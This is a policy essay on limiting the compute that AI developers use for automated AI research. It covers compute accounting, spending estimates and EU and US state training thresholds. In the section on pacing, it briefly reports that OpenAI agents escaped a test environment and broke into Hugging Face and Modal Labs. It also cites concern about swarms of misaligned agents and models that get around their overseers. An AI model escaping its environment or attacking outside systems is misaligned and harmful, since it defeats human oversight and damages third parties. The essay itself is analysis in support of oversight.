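# Limiting the Compute That AI Developers Use for Automated AI Research

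## Computing power, automated research and the idea of slowing it

Compute is the computing power that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use to build and run their models. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own or rent specialised chips in large data centres. They use some of these chips to answer customers' requests, others to train new models, and many to run experiments on how to train better ones. In 2026 AI agents also became heavy users of compute. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, writing code, running it and reacting to the result, and developers now give agents a good part of the daily work of AI research. Some researchers fear that AI systems that improve AI could make progress impossible to control. Since agents and experiments need chips, one possible response is to limit, or at least monitor, the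 compute used for research.

### Compute and its units

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, regardless of which chips were used. People who plan the use of a data centre often count in chip-hours instead. A chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, with a rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. No chip sustains its rated speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. A hundred thousand H100s running for ninety days at 40 per cent of the rated speed would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

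H100-equivalents measure capacity, while FLOP and chip-hours measure use. The difference matters for any limit because a company with a fixed number of chips can change what they do from one day to the next. It may use them for external inference, which means running trained models for customers outside the company, or as R&D compute, which covers all the experiments, generation of training data, research agents and training runs that go into making models.

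### From an idea to a finished model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new way of filtering training text would make models better at mathematics. She first trains two very small models that differ only in the filter and compares their scores, which might occupy a few chips for a few hours. A good result at this size proves little, because many improvements shrink or vanish as models grow. So she runs what researchers call scaling experiments, repeating the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the advantage holds. Each size uses perhaps ten times as much compute as the one before, so three such steps multiply the compute by a thousand.

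If the filter passes testing, engineers try it in combination with other candidate changes, since two changes that help separately can interfere with each other. They then use the best combination in the final training run, which produces a released model. This run includes post-training, a later stage in which developers shape the raw model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. Training a new leading model takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Experiment compute is the compute used to test ideas, including trial runs and models that no customer ever sees. On published estimates, it exceeds the compute used for final runs.

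OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an insider's account of much the same process. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and misbehaviour during training, and merge what works into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

Agents now do some of this work at almost every stage. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by research phase, using a list from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. The phases were deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August their output had grown in every category, especially technical help and monitoring runs, though high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. In the example of the text filter,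 an agent might write the filter, launch the two training jobs, notice at night that one has crashed, restart it and plot the scores. The researcher still chooses the question and decides whether the answer deserves a bigger test. In another sign of this shift, OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments reported falling attendance, and one team stopped holding them.

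These agents are an example of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. A model can therefore spend months helping to build its successor before anyone outside the company has tried it. The agents also don't fit well into the older division of compute into training and serving customers, because they are models in ordinary use whose task is the company's own research.

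### Why software could improve without new chips

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive one. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. The software loop has the shortest delay, because an improvement only has to wait for the next training run, which takes months at most, and post-training takes less. A new chip design takes many months to manufacture, and a new factory takes years to build.

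In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Software here includes training algorithms, model architectures, data, and the programs that turn a bare model into an agent. Better software lets the same machines do more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws on an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of five to fourteen months. After allowing for post-training and for evidence on running costs, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about six months for both training and running models. At that rate, a fixed fleet of chips could run four times as many copies of an equally capable model after a year, which would quadruple a company's research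 staff if the copies are competent researchers.

Whether the loop then speeds up or slows down depends on diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Progress accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, since each round then adds more than enough researchers to offset the greater difficulty of the next. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by about 2.3, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers in the next round. At 0.4, the factor is only about 1.3 and the loop slows down. Because the range includes values above and below one, Forethought gave the software loop roughly even odds of sustaining acceleration by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

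That arithmetic counts researchers but mostly leaves out what they need to work. If a company has a thousand chips and each test occupies a hundred of them for a day, it can run ten tests a day, whether its staff propose twenty ideas or twenty thousand. If it gives a hundred chips to agents that think up more ideas, it can run nine. Because agents and experiments share the same chips, compute might slow even a process that needs no new hardware.

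Forethought acknowledges two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion: fixed compute, which limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and the months that each training run takes. It expects ways around both, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" for progress, one that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. The two positions are compatible, but economists and AI researchers disagree on the empirical question of how much weight each deserves.

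### How far research is automated

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can take on clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's other figures suggest a modest reading of "intern". Over the previous six months, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once. OpenAI also warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments indicate, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

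Anthropic followed on 17 September with an index of the AI research that Claude performs inside the company. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explained that the index uses a scale by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work stood at AL3, where the model does large pieces under close direction, or above. No area had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The index measures how widely staff delegate work to Claude, so the AL4 figure does not imply that the company's work is 26 per cent faster.

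METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, came closer to measuring the speed of development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR's researchers interview its staff and see sensitive internal data, including scores of unreleased models. In November METR concluded that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though that share is very uncertain. The models still worked mainly as assistants.

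METR also found that growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. This is consistent with an early software loop, but it does not show what would happen if the same researchers and agents stopped getting more compute.

The first two of these accounts are self-reports, and METR's depends on data that Anthropic supplied. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so the public must trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Little better public data exists. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most of the available data consists of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect automation in real laboratories. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET,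 a policy centre at Georgetown University, traces nearly all the direct evidence to patchy, voluntary company releases.

### How pacing became a proposal

Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which developers reach AI of a given capability. The idea gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A statement called "Pacing the Frontier" followed a week after the disclosure, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories argued that competition stops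 any one company or country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI's growing part in building its successors had sharply accelerated progress since the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents (agents that pursue aims their developers did not intend) could do. He wanted outside evaluators embedded in every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue under his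 plan, but he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would give researchers time to make them safer. Altman publicly agreed that pacing was needed. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was proposing legal limits on how fast AI improves itself.

A limit on R&D compute is one possible tool of the kind the employees had in mind. It raises four questions. The first is whether compute limits research, or whether able agents would learn as much from fewer experiments. The second is whether anyone can define a limit that covers this research, when the same chip can serve a customer in the morning and run an experiment at night. The third is whether an outsider could check that a developer had kept to the limit. The fourth is how serious the drawbacks would be, since safety researchers also need chips and a developer that slows down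 may lose its lead to one that does not.

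## How AI developers divide their compute

Limiting research compute requires deciding which uses of chips count as research. Developers publish no standard breakdown of how they use their compute. Most public figures come from leaks and share offerings, and they follow accounting categories meant for investors, which are too coarse for setting a limit. The categories below are closer to what a limit would need. They sort chip time by purpose, because chips often run identical calculations for different purposes.

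| Use | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Final training | The run, including post-training, that produces a released model |
| Experiments | Runs of any size that test ideas, including full-sized models that the developer never releases |
| Data generation | Running models to write, filter or grade material for training |
| Research agents | Running models that do AI research inside the company, but not the experiments they launch |
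| Other internal use | Running models for staff in all other work, such as accounts or legal drafting |
| External inference | Running models for customers, whether they pay or not |
| Safety work | Tests and experiments meant to make models safer or to measure their dangers |
| Idle time | Chips that the developer pays for but that do no work, because of queues, crashes or spare capacity |

Safety work is spread across the R&D categories because safety researchers also run experiments and agents. A complete record of compute use would therefore have to label each job as safety or capabilities, as well as by type. When an agent launches a test run, the chips that run the agent count under research agents, and the chips that run the test count under experiments.

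### Hard cases

A developer that serves its customers from ten thousand chips might, when demand drops at night, have the same model write a million worked mathematics problems for training its successor. This data generation is part of R&D. But servers process many requests together, so a chip may handle a customer's question and a training example at the same time, and someone monitoring electricity use or counting busy chips would notice nothing unusual.

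Customers' conversations are even harder to classify. The chips that produce them are doing external inference, but the developer may later train on the conversations. A workable rule is to classify each job by the developer's reason for running it at the time, and not to reclassify it later. Even then, a developer under a limit would have a motive to offer a free service mainly to collect data.

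The same rule doesn't work for final training, because nobody knows until the end whether a run will produce a released model. If a developer abandons a disappointing three-month run, its chip-hours retroactively count as experiment compute. Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to separate training from inference. The model must attempt many problems before the training software can reward its successes, and producing those attempts is inference that happens inside a training run.

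It can also be unclear which company's compute a chip should count towards. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude from their own data centres, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked a fifth of the revenue and paid for none of the compute. Epoch follows each company's own accounting, and this choice may change its estimates by 10 to 25 per cent. For a limit on research, it matters more that the developer may not control these chips and so may be unable to move them to research.

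SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models, trains its own AI models and rents computing capacity to another developer. Willison (2026) quotes its share prospectus, in which the company describes training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A regulator that attributed all the chips in a data centre to its owner would count Anthropic's research there as SpaceX's.

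### What final training runs cost

The best-known estimate of how a developer divides its compute is for OpenAI in 2024. Journalists saw investor documents that listed OpenAI's spending as $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was one year's share of costs that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion of R&D compute. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion. Epoch AI combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

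Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied a cluster size of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion, so the estimate is imprecise. For other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. It put the total for final runs at about $500 million, or roughly 10 per cent of spending on R&D compute. The leaked documents relied on projections for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch warns against treating them as fully reliable. But if final runs had cost twice as much as Epoch estimates, they would still have made up only a fifth of the R&D total.

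Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out the conversion from FLOP to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a run achieves. The H800, a variant of the H100, is rated at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 25 per cent utilisation, it performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600 seconds). A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 5 per cent utilisation, the same run would cost five times as much, about $112 million.

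Utilisation this low is realistic for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. Their appendix instead gives 1 to 10 per cent for reinforcement learning. The inconsistency matters for any model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, because halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost.

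Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP because utilisation varies. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between jobs, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. If final runs take 10 per cent of R&D spending and achieve 35 per cent utilisation, while everything else achieves 15 per cent at the same price per chip-hour, final runs would perform about 21 per cent of the FLOP. Research would therefore make up a smaller share of compute under a limit written in FLOP than under one written in chip-hours, and the FLOP limit would not count idle chips.

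Denain and Wu used this method to check whether OpenAI was unusual. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. The researchers compared a year of each company's spending with the estimated cost of final runs for models released about a quarter later, and ran 50,000 simulations with varying assumptions about price, utilisation and missing FLOP counts. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute, with 22.6 per cent going to final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, with 12.3 per cent going to final runs. OpenAI's share is 9.6 per cent.

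MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the calculation still counts Hailuo's experiments in the R&D total. Z.ai's total omits hardware the company owns, so its true share may be below 12.3 per cent.

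Estimates put final runs at well under half of R&D spending in all three companies examined so far. Companies behind the frontier might put more of their compute into final runs, since they can copy what the leaders learned by experiment. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no firm conclusion from three companies. The estimates cover 2024 and 2025, before research agents became heavy users of compute, so the present shares could be quite different.

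### Research against customers

The line between R&D and external inference is easier to draw, because accountants match the cost of serving customers to the revenue it earns. According to leaked figures, OpenAI devoted about three quarters of its compute spending to R&D in 2024. The split was roughly even in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's spending on R&D compute still grew, because its total spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Half of the 2025 total is about $8 billion, some 60 per cent more than OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

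Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40. The first figure comes from press reports of training spending, which Epoch took to mean all R&D compute, and Epoch derived the second from Anthropic's reported profit margin. The total, $6.8 billion, is close to the $7.33 billion that Anthropic's IPO prospectus later gave for its 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

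The public version of that prospectus, known as an S-1, gives a rough idea of how Anthropic split its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in that period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27 per cent of the total. The outlet allowed up to $640 million for free users, which left at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and internal use. The same calculation gives just over 50 per cent for the first half of 2025, so this share rose even as Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold.

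These shares rest partly on the outlet's own calculations. They also group research agents with every other use of Claude by Anthropic's staff in a single remainder, so the 66 per cent is not a pure measure of R&D compute. Still, OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's apparently rose a year later, which suggests that companies have wide discretion over the split.

### The size and growth of the fleets

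Spending is an imperfect measure of computing capacity because developers pay different prices for different chips. Epoch AI (2026) therefore counts the fleets in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The estimates for the end of 2025 include rented chips and cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
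|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch's estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis. OpenAI disclosed that its computing used 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch calculated how many chips that power could run, assuming that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. The result was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.64 million from a separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud spending. The estimate for Anthropic has weaker support because it starts from a rival's guess, a leaked OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The intervals for Google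 DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the parent company's computing capacity each AI laboratory may use. Epoch acknowledges that all of its estimates involve some guesswork.

By these estimates OpenAI's capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Growth this fast can quickly offset a cut in research's share of compute. If a developer cut research from 60 per cent of its compute spending to 15 per cent while the total quadrupled over a year, it would end the year spending as much on research compute as before.

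### What moves the split

Customer demand is the most obvious pressure. Combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it cannot quickly add cheap capacity when demand surges. In the third quarter it rented $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), but customers still wanted more than it could supply.

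During such a shortage, developers lose sales when they use compute for research. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* (2026), a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, reports his estimate that the company could serve "billions of dollars more revenue" if its staff stopped using its models. Anthropic chooses to forgo that revenue, but a developer that a limit forced to cut its research could sell much of the freed capacity and use the income to buy more chips later.

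Developers can move computing capacity from training to serving customers more easily than in the other direction, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working in step, whereas a customer's request may need only a few. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design*, SpaceX's first Colossus data centre mixes several kinds of chip, which made it unsuitable for training Grok, and Anthropic uses it for inference instead.

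Research agents are shifting compute back towards internal use. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Epoch found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. Agents that write experiments faster than people do would also increase the compute needed to run those experiments. Developers have not made public how the extra compute is divided between the agents and their experiments.

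As developers do more reinforcement learning, chip time shifts towards training by more than a count of FLOP would suggest, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. If utilisation were 25 per cent in pre-training and 5 per cent in reinforcement learning, a model that used equal FLOP for both would need five times as many chip-hours for the reinforcement learning. Epoch guessed that the reinforcement learning that taught OpenAI's first reasoning models to work through problems took between 1 and 30 per cent as many FLOP as training their base models. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, so developers may be able to run it on some chips that would otherwise serve customers.

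### What no outsider can see

Anthropic's S-1 describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how the company decides the split. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share offering. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public only because the journalist Ed Zitron reported on them and the Financial Times verified his reporting, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. For Google DeepMind and Meta, even total compute is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

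These filings and estimates do not divide R&D into experiments, data generation and research agents, and they give no figure for safety work or idle time. Anthropic's published accounts would look the same whether its $5.93 billion went mainly to experiments or mainly to agents. A finer breakdown would require the developer's own records of which jobs ran on which chips, and why.

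## Why training-run thresholds do not count research compute

The main laws on advanced AI, including the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois, use compute only to identify which models need scrutiny. Each law sets a number of operations, and a developer whose model exceeds it in training takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's dangers and reporting serious incidents. The laws do not limit how large a model a developer may train or require it to break down its compute by purpose. Because the threshold applies to one model at a time, it leaves out most of the compute that goes into research.

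### What the laws count

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU market. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps only the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But it need not count compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research on more efficient training. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement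 on them.

The American threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the figure to Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in 2023 and later revoked by President Trump. New York adopted California's definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. Illinois did the same in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. On a plain reading, the definition does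 not cover experiments that precede the original training run.

| Kind of compute | EU guidelines (10^25) | California, New York and Illinois (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private training data | Counted, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
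| Training a larger model whose outputs then teach a smaller one | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Tests of a model's abilities and dangers | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Agents doing AI research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The laws also differ on very large experiments. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could run a full-sized test above 10^25 FLOP without triggering the threshold. The state definitions have no such exclusion, so a test run above 10^26 operations could produce a model that counts as a frontier model even if the developer never released it.

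### Models used only inside the company

The EU rules apply to models that a developer places on the EU market. The European Commission interprets this to include models used internally in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Whether AI research qualifies is unclear. A developer could argue that its research agents only help with future products, while a regulator could reply that the company's whole business depends on them.

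For models that reach the market, the developer must assess systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run, which is when the Commission considers a model's life to begin. The assessment therefore covers months of internal use before release. A model that a developer kept permanently for its own research might not be covered.

The American laws address internal use directly, although they define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law does not define. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a confidential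 summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York and Illinois impose similar duties.

These duties concern danger, and none requires a developer to report how many chips its agents use or how much they speed up research. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Doubling the pace of AI research would not by itself make an obedient model meet the definition, though a developer might reasonably include the dangers of the model's successors.

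### A year of uncounted compute

A rough calculation shows how much compute these thresholds could leave out. The European Commission gives a formula for estimating training compute from hardware, which works equally well for a whole fleet:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100-equivalents. An H100 has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers. At 30 per cent utilisation, the fleet would perform about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in a year.

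Suppose half of this compute goes to R&D, and a tenth of the R&D compute goes to final training runs. These are roughly the shares Epoch estimated for OpenAI's spending in 2025 and 2024, respectively. Final runs would then use about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, leaving about 7 × 10^27 for the rest of R&D, enough for about 700 experiments of 10^25 FLOP each. Each of these would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 39 days, so most real experiments are probably far smaller. At 10^23 FLOP each, the same compute would be enough for about 70,000 experiments.

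The calculation assumes that the fleet stays the same size all year, whereas OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled during 2025. It also treats shares of spending as shares of FLOP and assumes the same utilisation for every use. If research outside final runs achieved only 15 per cent utilisation, the remainder would be about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 370 large experiments. Some of that compute would go to data generation, agents and safety work, and the data generation might count towards the EU threshold. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) bases its fleet estimates on 8-bit speeds, so the 16-bit calculation assumes that switching formats slows the fleet's other chips as much as it slows an H100. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so the total would double for any work done in 8-bit.

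These corrections make little difference, because even the lower figure is 37 times the American threshold, and a developer could use that much compute on experiments without any single one reaching 10^25 FLOP.

### Experiments, agents and cheaper training

Training-run thresholds miss small experiments because the laws never add their compute together. Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A developer can learn a lot from runs a thousand times smaller than its final one, and a threshold low enough to cover those runs would also cover many harmless models from universities and small companies. To count experiments, a law would have to add up compute across the whole company over a fixed period, such as a year.

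Research agents fall outside the thresholds because they run models instead of training them. They may also use few FLOP relative to their influence. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are short pieces of text. Ten thousand agents based on a model with 100 billion active parameters, each processing ten million tokens a day, would use about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, less than one of the 700 experiments. Real totals could be much higher, since a developer may run far more agents, but the American thresholds would not count this compute at any scale.

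The EU position is less certain. The exemption for "lessons learnt by humans" suited a laboratory where people read the results. If an agent runs an experiment, draws the lesson and changes the next training run by itself, the exemption may not apply, and the experiment's compute could count toward the threshold under the general rule on contributing compute. The Commission expects its list of exemptions to change as technology evolves, which leaves it room to decide.

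More efficient training causes a separate problem, because a better model can need less compute than a worse one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks. This is because new methods for teaching models to reason made extra post-training much more valuable from about September 2024. Before then, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies with the test used.

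Finding and scaling up those methods took many experiments, and OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose by more than half between 2024 and 2025. Anyone tracking only final runs would have seen compute fall between the two models, even though research spending and performance both rose. GPT-5 may still have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs, so the comparison doesn't prove that leading models will drop below the thresholds, though they could over a longer period. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every six months, as Forethought estimates, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 about 20 months from now.

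Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The EU guidelines do not count the compute that trained the larger model toward the small model's total. The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered a distilled version of a frontier model if the distilled version's final training run cost more than $5 million. The version that replaced it dropped this rule.

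### What the thresholds were meant to do

Defenders of the thresholds can fairly reply that legislators never meant to limit research. The California Legislature wanted to warn officials and the public about serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise describes the compute and revenue tests as a way to reach the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks. The tests have been selective by that standard. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP when Illinois passed its law, though analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

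Training compute is also a practical measure because a developer plans a large run in advance, so it can estimate the total and notify the European Commission before training ends. It could hardly do the same for experiments, since one result may influence several later models or none. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable one at present. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and California's Department of Technology must review that state's definitions every year.

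The reply works for experiments and agents, because a regulator can test whether a model is dangerous without knowing how many trial runs led to it. It is weaker for training that needs less compute and for models that stay inside the company, because in both cases a dangerous model can fall outside the group the thresholds were meant to select. The thresholds are the wrong tool for slowing research, although a cap on training runs might serve as a backstop to other limits.

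### Rules that attach to the company

Another option is to regulate developers according to their size. New York's original bill defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. This test applied to the whole company, but it counted only the cost of final training runs, so it would still have left out most R&D spending. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amended law uses revenue instead.

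Illinois, like California and New York, applies its heavier duties to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. But the revenue test applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a rich company with smaller models is exempt. A company with a frontier model, billions of dollars from investors and few customers is also exempt, at least from the framework and internal-use duties. A company that used nearly all its chips for automated research and sold almost nothing could therefore avoid the duties most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

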